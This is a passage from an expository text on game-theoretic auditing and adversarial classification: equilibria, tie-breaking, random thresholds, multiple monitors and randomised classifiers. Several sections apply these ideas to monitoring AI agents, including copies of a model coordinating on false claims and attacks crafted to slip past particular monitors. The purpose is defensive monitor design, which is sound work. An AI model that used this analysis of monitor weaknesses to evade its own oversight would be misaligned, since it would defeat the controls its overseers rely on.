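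The algorithm is faster than Blocki and colleagues' partly because it takes the penalties as given. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties never hurt the designer, because the designer can reduce audits in proportion and leave every agent's incentives unchanged. But their model includes no downside to harsh penalties, which was the reason for keeping penalties moderate in the hospital.

In their simulations, when most agents really are of the highest type, the designer does better to let everyone claim to be that type than to pay for audits that would expose the few liars. They also vary the number of types from 2 to 200 and find that the designer's payoff rises quickly at first as types are added, then flattens. If this holds more widely, an organisation can probably manage with a moderate number of risk categories.

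### The worst equilibrium

Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the designer. With fixed audit probabilities, this assumption matters only when agents are indifferent, because no agent's payoff depends on what the others report. It matters much more when the designer has a fixed number of audits, because false reports then spread those audits more thinly.

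Suppose that, of 1,000 agents, 649 would be paid 1 for an honest report, 333 would be paid 2 and 18 would be paid 3. The penalty for a false report is 1.5 more than the payment it claims. If all the agents are honest, about 103 audits are enough to make lying unprofitable. But if they all claim 3, 200 audits cover only 20% of the claims. A false claim then earns 3 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.1 on average, which is more than the 1 or 2 a lying agent would get for an honest report, so no liar gains by switching to the truth. By Das and colleagues' formula, no audit rule can exclude this outcome with fewer than about 222 audits. Benefit claimants who don't know one another might never coordinate on it, but copies of the same AI model may well make the same choice without coordinating, so a company that runs many copies has more reason to plan for it.

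A designer might hope to do better by waiting for the reports and auditing more heavily if suspiciously many agents claim a high type. Das and colleagues prove that, when the designer pays for each audit, such reactive rules gain nothing over the best fixed probabilities under two conditions:

- the penalty rises no faster than the payment in proportional terms, so that a report with twice the payment carries at most twice the penalty;
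- there are so many agents that no single report changes the overall pattern.

The designer must also know how common each type is, although Das and colleagues give a separate learning method for when this is unknown.

The proof starts from the fact that agents respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing. Any behaviour a reactive rule produces would therefore also be an equilibrium under some fixed probabilities. A reactive rule can still rule out bad equilibria, for example by threatening to audit everyone if the reports show the wrong pattern. When the penalty condition holds, all liars make the same false report in the designer's best equilibrium, and a fixed rule can bring this about by making that report slightly more attractive than the others. If penalties rise faster than payments, the best equilibrium may spread the liars over several reports, and the argument no longer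 holds. The proof also does not cover a team of ten people, where each report visibly changes the pattern.

With a hard budget, Das and colleagues study only reactive rules, because a fixed allocation might reserve more audits for one kind of report than there are reports of that kind.

### How the attacker breaks ties

The equalising rule leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, so the designer's payoff can depend on which one the attacker chooses. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that most algorithms for security games produce such ties, because they avoid assigning too many or too few resources to any target. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* the attacker breaks ties in the designer's favour, and in a *weak* one against the designer.

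In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter to the designer which of two equally profitable attacks the attacker chooses, because equal payoffs for the attacker mean equal losses for the designer. But it does matter to the company that loses 4 from a missed fraudulent payment and 20 from a missed data theft. At the audit probabilities that equalise the attacker's payoffs, the attacker earns 2.44 from either attack, while the company's average loss is 2.49 if the attacker chooses the payment and 15.6 if the attacker chooses the data theft.

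The usual answer is to break the tie in advance, as in the small game of rows and columns. If the company moves 0.01 audits a day from payments to exports, the payment earns the attacker 2.64 and the export 2.28. The attacker then strictly prefers the payment, and the company's loss rises only from 2.49 to 2.53. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) uses this argument to defend the assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The argument also applies to deterrence. At 1.04 audits a day the attacker is indifferent between violating and doing nothing, while at 1.05 the attacker loses about 0.04 even on the best violation.

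If the attacker breaks ties against the designer, there may be no best rule. In an example from Das and colleagues, half the agents have an honest payment of 1 and half have 2, a false claim to the higher type carries a penalty of 4, and each audit costs 1. If the designer audits exactly 25% of the higher claims, agents of the lower type earn 1 whether they lie or not. The designer gets 1.875 if they tell the truth but only 0.25 if they lie. Any rate slightly above 25% makes them honest and gives the designer nearly 1.875, but the designer could always earn slightly more by moving closer to 25%, so no rate reaches 1.875. Das and colleagues' algorithm therefore aims to come within a chosen distance of the best payoff.

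The small shift is not always possible. Guo and colleagues describe a game with four targets and one guard, who must follow one of four fixed schedules. Under the favourable assumption, the defender's best strategy yields −1/3. But no small change to that strategy makes the attacker strictly prefer the target the defender hopes for, and such changes secure at most about −2/3. A quite different strategy secures almost −1/2. In this game, the favourable assumption therefore overstates the defender's payoff and leads the defender to choose the wrong strategy. Auditors who read an AI agent's whole session at once may face a similar restriction, because they cannot check one action less often without also checking the others less often.

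Even where the shift is possible, it can be too small. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if the payoffs are drawn at random, an optimal commitment that involves real randomising is almost always unstable: the attacker has another best response that is worse for the designer. The designer can still get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff by moving slightly away from the tie. But after a small move, an attacker who miscalculates a little, or who accepts a slightly lower payoff, may still choose the option that the designer most wants to avoid. Moving 0.01 audits gives the company a margin of 0.36 against such errors and lowers its payoff by 0.04. Moving 0.05 gives a margin of 1.8 and lowers its payoff by 0.2. The margin the company needs depends on how accurately the attacker judges its own payoffs, which the company would have to estimate from evidence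 outside the game.

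## What the optimal random threshold looks like

In the audit game, the designer can choose a separate probability for every target. A random threshold on the attacker's reward allows less freedom, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* shows why the designer does no worse with one and gives a formula for how often to use each threshold.

### A game over single actions

The designer sees an action and decides whether to flag it. With probability q the action comes from an attacker, who chose it with the audit rule in mind. Otherwise it comes from an innocent user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution. Let h(r) be the share of innocent actions that would have been worth r to an attacker. For example, an innocent payment to a new supplier may look exactly like a theft worth 3.

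An attacker who takes an action worth r keeps r even when the designer flags it, but then incurs a penalty c. This assumption suits checks that come after the attacker has already profited. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio give the example of a malicious app that has made money by the time the store removes it. Here the penalty is the future income the attacker loses through the ban, and the designer counts the same amount as a gain.

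Each false alarm costs the designer e. There are (1 − q)/q innocent actions for every attack, so the designer's average payoff per attack is

−(r − c·D(r)) − e·F·(1 − q)/q.

The first part is the attacker's payoff with the sign reversed, and the second is the bill for false alarms.

### Why thresholds are enough

With five kinds of action, there are 32 possible classifiers, since the designer can flag any subset of the five. There are only six thresholds, one at each reward and one too high to flag anything. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of action and about 2 to the power of a million classifiers. The proof that the designer can ignore nearly all of these classifiers has three steps.

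1. Both payoffs depend on the designer's strategy only through D. The attacker cares how likely the designer is to flag an action, and it makes no difference which of many classifiers does the flagging.
2. In equilibrium D never falls as r rises. If the attacker uses two actions, both must earn the same on average, so the designer must flag the more valuable one more often. If the attacker never uses an action, every flag on it is a false alarm and the designer stops flagging it. The attacker would then switch to that action if it were worth more than the others earn, so the unused actions must be the less valuable ones.
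3. A random threshold can produce any D that never falls. The designer flags an action worth r whenever the threshold is r or lower. Giving the threshold r_i the probability D(r_i) − D(r_(i−1)) therefore produces exactly the detection function D, and any probability left over goes to never flagging.

The second step assumes that innocent users take each kind of action at least some of the time. If they never take a certain action, flagging it produces no false positives, and the attacker avoids it unless it is the most valuable action. The theorem still holds without this assumption.

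A monitor should therefore be equally likely to flag two actions that are worth the same to the attacker, even if one is much rarer among innocent users. Flagging the rare one more often would drive the attacker to the common one. Many standard classifiers, such as logistic regression, fit a boundary of a fixed shape to past data. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that no amount of training makes such a classifier optimal if the attacker's rewards do not follow that shape.

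### The two equilibrium formulas

If the attacker uses the actions worth r_(i−1) and r_i, both must have the same average payoff. Hence c·D(r_i) − c·D(r_(i−1)) = r_i − r_(i−1), and the probability of the threshold r_i is

(r_i − r_(i−1)) / c.

The designer's own costs do not appear in this formula, which depends only on the attacker's rewards and penalty.

The attacker's probabilities have to leave the designer indifferent in turn. If the attacker chooses the action worth r with probability a(r), flagging that action gains the designer c·a(r) per attack and costs e·h(r)·(1 − q)/q in false alarms. These are equal when

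a(r) = h(r) · (e/c) · (1 − q)/q.

The attacker therefore copies the innocent distribution, scaled up by a constant, over the more valuable actions and ignores the rest.

The copying stops at the reward where either player's probabilities, added up from the highest reward down, first reach 1. If the designer's total reaches 1 first, the designer gives the lowest threshold in the mixture whatever probability remains, and the attacker adds its leftover probability to the highest reward. If the attacker's total reaches 1 first, or both totals reach 1 at the same reward, the attacker reduces its probability on the lowest reward so that its total is exactly 1, and the designer assigns its leftover probability to never flagging. Exact ties can produce more than one equilibrium.

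### An example with five rewards

Suppose actions are worth 1 to 5 to an attacker, the penalty is 2.5, an attacker is present with probability 0.05, and each false alarm adds 0.5 to the defender's loss. There are then 19 innocent actions per attack, so false alarms add 9.5F. Each full step between thresholds gets probability 1/2.5 = 0.4, so thresholds 5 and 4 get 0.4 each and threshold 3 gets the remaining 0.2. The attacker's scaling constant is 9.5/2.5 = 3.8, so the attacker chooses the action worth 3 with probability 0.570 and the action worth 4 with probability 0.266. The action worth 5 gets 0.114 plus the leftover 0.050, for a total of 0.164.

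| Reward | Innocent share | Probability of this threshold | D | Attacker's probability | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.570 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.266 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.164 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |

The last column shows that the attacker is indifferent between 3, 4 and 5 and does worse with 1 or 2. The next table checks the designer's side. In its third column the attacker keeps to the probabilities above, while in the fourth the attacker responds to the designer's rule.

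| Designer's rule | F | Payoff against the equilibrium attacker | Payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2 | 50% | −5.84 | −7.25 |
| Threshold 3 | 25% | −3.47 | −4.88 |
| Threshold 4 | 10% | −3.47 | −3.95 |
| Threshold 5 | 3% | −3.47 | −4.29 |
| Never flag | 0% | −3.59 | −5.00 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 10.2% | −3.47 | −3.47 |

Thresholds 3, 4 and 5 are equally good for the designer, and no other threshold is better. The best fixed threshold is 4, and the attacker responds to it by taking 3 every time. The optimal random threshold flags almost the same share of innocent actions as the fixed one, but cuts the attacker's average gain from 3 to 2.5 and improves the designer's payoff by about 12%.

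The equilibrium attacker also makes the monitor's evidence much less useful. Actions worth 3 and actions worth 4 each have a one in six chance of being a violation, so estimating that chance doesn't help the designer distinguish between them. At that probability, the expected gain from flagging, 2.5/6, equals the expected loss from a false alarm, 0.5 × 5/6.

### Penalties, budgets and very high thresholds

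A larger penalty raises the designer's payoff when the threshold is random but not when it is fixed. If c doubles to 5, an attacker facing a fixed threshold of 4 still takes 3 and incurs no penalty, so the designer's payoff stays at −3.95. With a random threshold, the formulas now give probability 0.2 to each of the thresholds 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the designer flags nothing the remaining 20% of the time. The attacker's average gain falls to 1, and the designer's payoff rises to −2.67.

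This mixture flags 17.6% of innocent actions, compared with 10.2% before. The game has a penalty for false alarms but no fixed audit budget, so a designer with a limited number of audits has to raise the penalty until the flags fit. With c back at 2.5, raising e from 0.5 to 0.55 replaces threshold 3 in the mixture with never flagging. F then drops to 5.2%, while the attacker's average gain rises from 2.5 to 3. A fixed threshold of 4 also holds the attacker's gain to 3 but flags 10% of innocent actions, so randomising nearly halves the false alarms in this example.

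In simulations by Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker's payoff also rises in steps as the penalty for false alarms increases. A designer whose budget falls between two steps can choose at random between the two mixtures. Here, choosing each with probability 1/2 gives F = 7.7% and limits the attacker's payoff to 2.75.

It is harder to accept that the mixture includes very high thresholds. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) studies a simpler version in which a network's defender must tell a spy from a spammer. The spy wants to attack a file server with sensitive data as often as possible. The spammer mostly attacks the mail server and hits the file server only occasionally, so it represents the innocent user. Each attack on the file server is worth the same amount to the spy, so the thresholds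 inside the mixture all have the same probability.

In one example with seven time slots, a spy gains 1 per attack and loses 15 if detected, and a spammer hits the file server in 10% of slots. The defender uses each threshold from two to seven attacks with probability 1/15 and classifies everyone as a spammer the other 60% of the time. A spy who attacks in all seven slots therefore escapes detection 60% of the time, although a spammer would hit the server in all seven only once in ten million cases.

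Flagging seven attacks more often would not lower the spy's best payoff, because the spy earns just as much from one attack as from seven. But always flagging seven attacks would lower the defender's payoff by less than 0.00001 through extra false alarms, and it would catch any spy too careless to work out the equilibrium. The formula is exact for an attacker who never errs, and designers can reasonably depart from it at counts that innocent users very rarely reach.

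### Why announcing the mixture costs nothing

The attacker cannot affect false alarms, so adding the designer's loss from them to the attacker's payoff does not change the attacker's preferences. It does make the game zero-sum, with the same equilibria as before. The designer's equilibrium mixture of thresholds therefore maximises the designer's worst-case payoff, as any equilibrium strategy does for its player in a zero-sum game.

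In the example, the designer gets −3.47 if the attacker takes 3, 4 or 5; −2.97 if it takes 2; and −1.97 if it takes 1. No other rule guarantees more than −3.47. An attacker who reads the probabilities in a public document can do no better than one who guesses them, so the designer neither loses nor gains by publishing them, whereas the arms-control inspector gains.

The designer has to hide each draw. If the attacker learned the threshold before acting, it would earn 2.5, 3 or 4 when the threshold is 3, 4 or 5 respectively, and 3.3 on average. The designer's payoff would fall to −4.27, below the −3.95 from fixing the threshold at 4. A company that draws one threshold in the morning and uses it all day runs this risk if an attacker can test the monitor with harmless actions.

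The guarantee also covers attackers who do not calculate, such as a script that makes the same attack everywhere, but the designer may be able to do better against them. Against a script that always takes 3, flagging only the actions worth 3 gives the designer −1.93 instead of −3.47. Unlike a threshold, this rule leaves larger actions unflagged, so an attacker who noticed it would switch to 5 at once. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first identifying the attackers who follow a consistent pattern, then using the mixture for the rest.

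Keeping a monitor's inputs secret can help for a while. In one of the paper's simulations, an attacker can access a valuable server up to twice while scanning the rest of the network. An aggressive scan is worth more to the attacker but produces many failed connections, which are uncommon among innocent users. The designer first monitors only visits to the server, then adds failed connections as a second feature. The designer's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the change. Once the attacker finds out, the designer loses much of that gain but is still better off than with one feature. By the model's formulas, the attacker earns 5.1 in equilibrium whether the designer uses one feature or both, so the second feature helps only by cutting false alarms from 9% of innocent users to 1.8%.

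### What the result assumes

The worst-case guarantee requires the designer's loss from a violation to equal the attacker's gain. If the two amounts differ, the guarantee no longer holds, although the same strategies still form a Nash equilibrium because flagging does not change the difference. Suppose the company loses 15 from a violation worth 5 to the attacker. The company's equilibrium payoff is then about −5.1, and it falls to −13.5 if the attacker, who is indifferent, always chooses 5. As in the audit game, a small shift removes this indifference. If the company moves a little probability from threshold 3 to threshold 4 and announces the new mixture, the attacker chooses 3 and the company's payoff returns to nearly −3.47.

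The model also assumes that the attacker keeps its reward when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption fails for spam, because a filtered message never reaches its reader. It also fails for a monitor that blocks an AI agent's action before it runs, as in Claude Code's auto mode. It fits better when auditors read the logs afterwards.

A third assumption is that the penalty is the same for every violation. Tax fines, however, usually grow with the amount hidden. When penalties vary, the simple formula for the threshold probabilities no longer applies, and the designer may need to rank actions by something other than their reward.

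Finally, both players in the model know all the payoffs, there is only one kind of attacker, and the game is played once. In practice a designer has to estimate rewards and penalties, and an error in c makes every threshold probability wrong. If the true penalty in the example were 2 instead of 2.5, an attacker facing the same mixture would earn on average 2.6 by choosing 3, 2.8 by choosing 4 and 3 by choosing 5, and so would always choose 5.

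### When detection takes away the reward

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný start from an existing detector. Its error curve shows the share of attacks it catches at each false-alarm rate F, and each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold. An attacker picks one of these thresholds and launches the strongest attack that would pass it. Their running example is an intruder who guesses passwords. Faster guessing is worth more to the intruder, but the defender blocks the intruder's address if the guessing rate exceeds the current threshold.

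A caught attacker gets nothing for the attack and pays the penalty c. The equalising rule from the audit game then holds the attacker to an average payoff of m by setting

D(r) = (r − m) / (r + c).

The detection probability now rises more slowly at high rewards, because a larger attack also loses more when the defender catches it.

Rewards in this model vary continuously, and Lisý and colleagues prove that the best mixture may need infinitely many thresholds. In their example, attacks are worth between 1 and 2, the penalty is 1, and the defender wants to make every attack unprofitable. The defender uses the strictest threshold half of the time and the threshold that raises the fewest false alarms on ordinary traffic 40% of the time. The defender spreads the other 10% continuously over the thresholds between them. Adding another threshold in this range to any finite set would prevent some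 false alarms, but the improvement soon becomes small, and a defender can usually get within 5% of the optimum with at most 120 thresholds.

Lisý and colleagues tested the method on error curves from a real network intrusion detector, with attackers who respond optimally. Over 34 curves, an announced mixture of thresholds beat the best fixed threshold by 5 to 20%, and by 15% on average. A Nash equilibrium mixture beat it by 0.5 to 14%, and by 9% on average. The two results differ because the attacker's penalty is not a gain for the defender, so the game is not equivalent to a zero-sum one. Without an announcement, the attacker also has to randomise, which they identify as the main reason for the defender's higher losses. In this game, the designer can therefore gain by publishing the mixture.

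In one announced mixture, the defender chose 54% of the time the threshold that was best against ordinary traffic, and used stricter thresholds often enough to make the attacker cut the strength of its attack by more than half. Mixing only two thresholds gave much of the benefit and would be far easier to run.

These gains come from calculations on measured curves, not from tests against a real attacker. The mixtures may also be impractical for many organisations. The mixture just described uses a threshold with F just below 80% in 13.5% of draws. Averaged over all draws, that threshold alone would flag nearly 11% of innocent events, far more than most teams could examine by hand.

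Lisý and colleagues also point out that a common practice in machine learning may not work against an adaptive attacker. When an error curve has a dip, engineers often repair it by choosing at random between two thresholds, one on each side of the dip. If attacks stay the same, this yields the same average F as the threshold in the middle and catches more attacks. But an adaptive attacker responds to the two thresholds actually in use, and may choose a much stronger attack than it would against the one in the middle.

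### When the designer does not know which attacker it faces

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau drop two of these assumptions. The attacker may be any of several types, and the designer knows only how likely each type is. An action can be worth any amount to a given type if the designer misses it, and any lower amount if the designer catches it. The earlier model lets attackers keep the full reward after detection, which Roussillon and Loiseau argue is unreasonable in applications such as bank fraud.

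The designer's strategy comes down to one number for each type, G_i, which is the average payoff the designer allows that type. Let u_i be what an action earns type i if missed, and −d_i what it earns if caught. By the equalising rule, holding type i to G_i takes a detection probability of at least

(u_i − G_i) / (u_i + d_i).

The optimal D is the largest of these values over all the types, or zero if they are all negative. Suppose an action is worth 2 to a thief and 4 to a saboteur, both keep the reward when caught but incur a penalty of 2.5, and the designer limits each one's expected payoff to 2.5. The designer would not need to flag the action if the thief were the only type, but flags it 60% of the time because of the saboteur.

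To carry out the strategy, the designer draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each action and flags the action if its detection probability D is at least that number, so the threshold now applies to D itself. In the five-reward example with G = 2.5, a draw below 0.2 flags rewards of 3 and up, a draw between 0.2 and 0.6 flags 4 and 5, and a higher draw flags only 5. These three cases have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, as before.

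The general formula also gives the benefit of checking earlier. If the designer in the same example can stop a flagged action before the attacker gains from it, a caught attacker just loses 2.5. The best value of G then falls from 2.5 to 1, and D ranges from 0.22 for an action worth 2 to 0.53 for one worth 5. The designer's payoff improves from −3.47 to −2.50, although F rises to 15.8%.

Choosing the limits G_i requires balancing the attackers' gains against false alarms. The designer's guaranteed payoff is a concave function of these few numbers, however many kinds of action there are. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the designer can find the limits from a labelled sample of past actions, without first estimating how innocent users behave or how common each type is. The probability of finding an exact optimum approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows, though the rate depends on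 the problem and may be slow. Having only a few limits to learn also makes it practical to learn them during use.

The example uses 284,807 European card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. An adaptive fraudster replaces the real ones and gains the amount of a payment if it passes and nothing if the bank catches it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction of the payment's amount. The bank flags a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9 when this fraction is 0.6% and about 0.1 when it is 7.4%. Under these payoffs, the flagging probability D is 1 − G/amount, where G is the limit on the fraudster's average gain. G is therefore roughly €70 in the first case and €630 in the second.

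The illustration uses only one feature of the data, the amount of each payment, and Roussillon and Loiseau do not present it as ready for use. Their method also handles a narrower kind of uncertainty than most organisations face. The designer does not need to know which type of attacker is present, but must list the possible types and specify what every action is worth to each. If an attacker's aim is missing from the list, the mixture of thresholds will have been designed for attackers with different rewards.

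## When randomising helps and when it does not

In the intrusion-detection games that Lisý and colleagues solved, announced random thresholds beat the best fixed threshold by 5 to 20%. In other games, randomising gains nothing. The gain depends mainly on whether the attacker has one violation that works well against every rule the designer might use. A random rule is also always harder to explain and check.

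### One counter for every rule

If the attacker does not adapt, choosing at random among several rules catches the average of what those rules catch, so always using the best rule catches at least as much. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks, where randomness does not improve average performance on a fixed distribution of inputs. Randomness can help against an adversary who picks the worst input, if no single input defeats all the best rules.

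Suppose a company has two monitors for an AI agent's actions but can run only one of them on each action. The attacker can choose between two types of attack, A and B, which are worth the same. The table shows how likely each type is to be detected under each rule for choosing a monitor.

| Rule | Attack A | Attack B | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Monitor 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
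| Monitor 1 with probability 5/12, otherwise monitor 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Attack B works well against monitor 1 and attack A works well against monitor 2, but neither works well against both. If the company uses monitor 1 with probability p, it detects A with probability 0.3 + 0.6p and B with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. These are equal at p = 5/12, where the company catches either attack 55% of the time. No other way of running one monitor per action guarantees a higher detection rate, because either monitor catches an attacker who picks A or B with equal probability 55% of the time.

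Now suppose that monitor 1 detects A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, while monitor 2 detects A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.4. Monitor 2 is better against A, but the attacker never uses A because both monitors are less likely to detect B. Any use of monitor 2 lowers the detection of B below 0.6, so the company should always run monitor 1. In the table of detection probabilities, 0.6 is the lowest number in its row and the highest in its column, which game theorists call a *saddle point*. When a table has a saddle point, neither player gains by randomising.

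With more than two rules, the defender must also consider attackers who choose their attacks at random. Suppose the company in the first example buys a third monitor that detects A and B with probability 0.6 each. The company should use the new monitor alone, even though no single type of attack works well against all three. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose between A and B, each old monitor detects the attack with probability 0.55 and the new one with probability 0.6, so no mixture of monitors can guarantee more than 0.6. Randomising helps only if no attack policy, including a random one, can hold every fixed rule down to the detection probability that the best fixed rule guarantees.

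This test assumes that whatever the attacker gains, the designer loses. In the small game of rows and columns, row a is better for the leader whichever column the follower chooses. But the leader gets more by committing to an equal mixture of the two rows than to either row alone, because the mixture changes which column the follower prefers.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove a version of the test for a bank or university that publishes its decision rule, knowing that applicants may alter their applications to pass. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a designer can always put all the probability on one rule. It is strictly better if the best fixed rule makes some errors and two equally good rules have no shared best response. This may happen when the data are redundant. For example, if one rule relies on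 income records and another on payment history, an applicant has to falsify both to be sure of passing.

In the proof, an applicant's best response is the one that causes the most errors. This assumption fits an attacker better than a qualified applicant, whose changes may lead the bank to the right decision.

A limit on false alarms can leave the defender with a single best rule. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, study a defender who sees a sequence of n observations and must decide whether it came from an innocent source. The false-alarm rate must fall at least as fast as e^(−λn) as n grows. The attacker can alter a guilty sequence by a limited amount. The defender's best test measures how far the frequencies in the sequence diverge from those of the innocent source, and raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds λ. For large n, this fixed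 test does as well as any randomised test, whatever the attacker does.

Randomising fails here because every test that a mixture uses regularly must meet the limit by itself. If a mixture uses some test 10% of the time, the mixture's F is at least a tenth of that test's F, and a factor of ten doesn't change an exponential rate. A company that only has to keep to an average of 200 audits a day has more freedom, because it can offset a day with 300 flags with a day with 100.

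### Randomising as a substitute for more checks

In the first two-monitor example, the company randomised because it could run only one monitor per action. If it can run both and flag an action when either fires, it misses an attack only when both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, it detects A with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93 and B with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84, so its guaranteed detection probability rises from 0.55 to 0.84.

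Assuming independence is convenient, but the comparison does not depend on it. Even if the weaker monitor catches only attacks that the stronger one also catches, running both detects A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. The serious danger is a version of an attack that neither monitor can detect, which would lower all the numbers in the table.

Running both monitors takes twice as much computing as running one chosen at random, and it raises more false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 2% of innocent actions, running one at random flags 2% of them and running both flags almost 4%. A company that has enough computing to run both might therefore still have too few auditors to review the flagged actions.

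The company could keep its computing bill unchanged by running both monitors on a random half of its actions and neither on the rest. This would detect A with probability 0.465 and B with probability 0.42, which is worse than running one randomly chosen monitor on every action. A second monitor on the same action catches only what the first missed, so it adds less than running a monitor on an action that would otherwise go unchecked. If the company can afford three runs for every two actions, it should run both monitors on a random half of the actions and one on each of the others, choosing monitor 1 for about 34% of those. This raises the guaranteed detection probability to 0.72.

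Scarce audits are also why the coin toss helped in the invoice example. A fixed threshold of 50 would limit the attacker's payoff just as well, but it would require one and a half times as many audits. If the company had enough auditors for that, it would have no reason to toss the coin.

### A random threshold as noise in the score

Adding random noise to a monitor's score has the same effect as randomising its threshold. In the example with five rewards, the designer could fix the threshold at 5 and add 2, 1 or 0 to each score with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An action worth 3 would reach the threshold with probability 0.2, one worth 4 with probability 0.6, and one worth 5 every time, as before. In general, a score s reaches a random threshold T whenever s + (t − T) reaches a fixed threshold t.

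The same equivalence appears in research on image classifiers. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) treats a classifier that adds noise to its inputs as a random choice among shifted copies of one fixed classifier. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) relates the amount of injected noise to how well a network withstands attack.

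A monitor whose scores already contain errors may therefore need no random threshold. Suppose that a theft worth r in the invoice example now scores r plus a normally distributed error that the thief cannot predict. The penalty and the largest possible theft are both still 100, and innocent payments reach each threshold as often as before. Both rules in the table then flag an average of 200 innocent payments a day.

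| Standard deviation of the error | Attacker's best payoff, threshold 60 | Attacker's best payoff, coin between 50 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 38.6 | 32.2 |
| 20 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| 30 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| 40 | 15.9 | 16.6 |

An error of 10 in the score lowers the attacker's payoff by about 20, twice as much as the coin does when the score is perfectly predictable. The coin still helps when the error is 10, but it helps less as the error grows. At an error of 40, the coin does slight harm. The score is then so weakly related to the size of a theft that the attacker takes the full 100, and more randomness only makes such a large theft easier to miss.

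The table holds the scores of innocent payments fixed, so its figures do not show that an inaccurate monitor is a good one. In practice, a less accurate monitor usually separates thefts from innocent payments less well, so it needs more audits to catch the same thefts. A designer who wants randomness is better off adding it to the threshold, where it is easy to measure and adjust.

The errors must also be unpredictable to the attacker. Many monitors are fixed programs that give the same action the same score every time, so their errors look random only to someone who cannot run them. An attacker who has a copy of the monitor, or enough chances to test it, can find out how a planned theft will score, and the top row of the table applies again. A company that relies on such errors is relying on secrecy, whereas a random threshold still works against an attacker who has a copy.

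### The dispute over randomised classifiers

Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether random choice makes classifiers safer. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) argue against relying on a secret fixed rule, because if a defender can efficiently learn a good classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn the same classifier. If the defender switches at random between two classifiers, the attacker's best imitation is sometimes wrong. Its error rate is Δ, the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, multiplied by the probability that the defender uses the less used classifier.

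They then consider an attacker who crafts an input that is certain to fool one of the two classifiers. The other classifier catches it with probability Δ. If the defender uses classifier 1 with probability p, an attack on classifier 1 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)Δ and an attack on classifier 2 with probability 1 − pΔ. The defender should therefore use each classifier half the time, even if one is much more accurate on ordinary data. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

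This benefit is small when both classifiers are good, because accurate classifiers rarely disagree. Two classifiers that each make errors on 3% of inputs can disagree on at most 6%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 97% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw this effect in experiments with two spam filters trained on Enron emails. They gave each filter half of the features and chose between the filters at random. This made the filters harder to imitate, but the advantage faded as the training data grew and the filters became more alike.

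The model also measures disagreement on ordinary inputs, while an attacker's crafted inputs may be unusual. Two monitors that agree on nearly all harmless actions could still differ greatly on attacks, as in the two-monitor example. The relevant measure for an audit rule is how often one monitor catches attacks designed to evade the other.

Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should usually just run the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which hit a broad class of inputs without careful selection. Randomising can help when attacks on the more accurate classifier do much more damage and the attacker can be drawn towards the other one. If an attacker knows an input that fools both classifiers, the attack succeeds however the defender randomises between them.

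Later work allowed a wider range of random rules. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates learning what attackers prefer from deciding what to do about each input. The decisions can then be random and stay within operating limits, such as a cap on inspections. The resulting linear program is too large to solve directly, so the method repeatedly computes the attacker's best response and adds it as a new constraint.

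Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let the attacker randomise as well, because real spammers and malware writers insert random text and code to avoid detection. They report a better balance between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, even when attacks differed from those assumed in the design. Their explanation is that an attacker who is unsure of the classifier has to change each message or file more to evade it just as often.

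The strongest claims for randomising concerned image classifiers, neural networks that tiny changes to a picture can fool. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued that a random classifier can outperform any fixed one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their random mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) supported the theory by proving that this kind of game always has approximate equilibria in mixed strategies.

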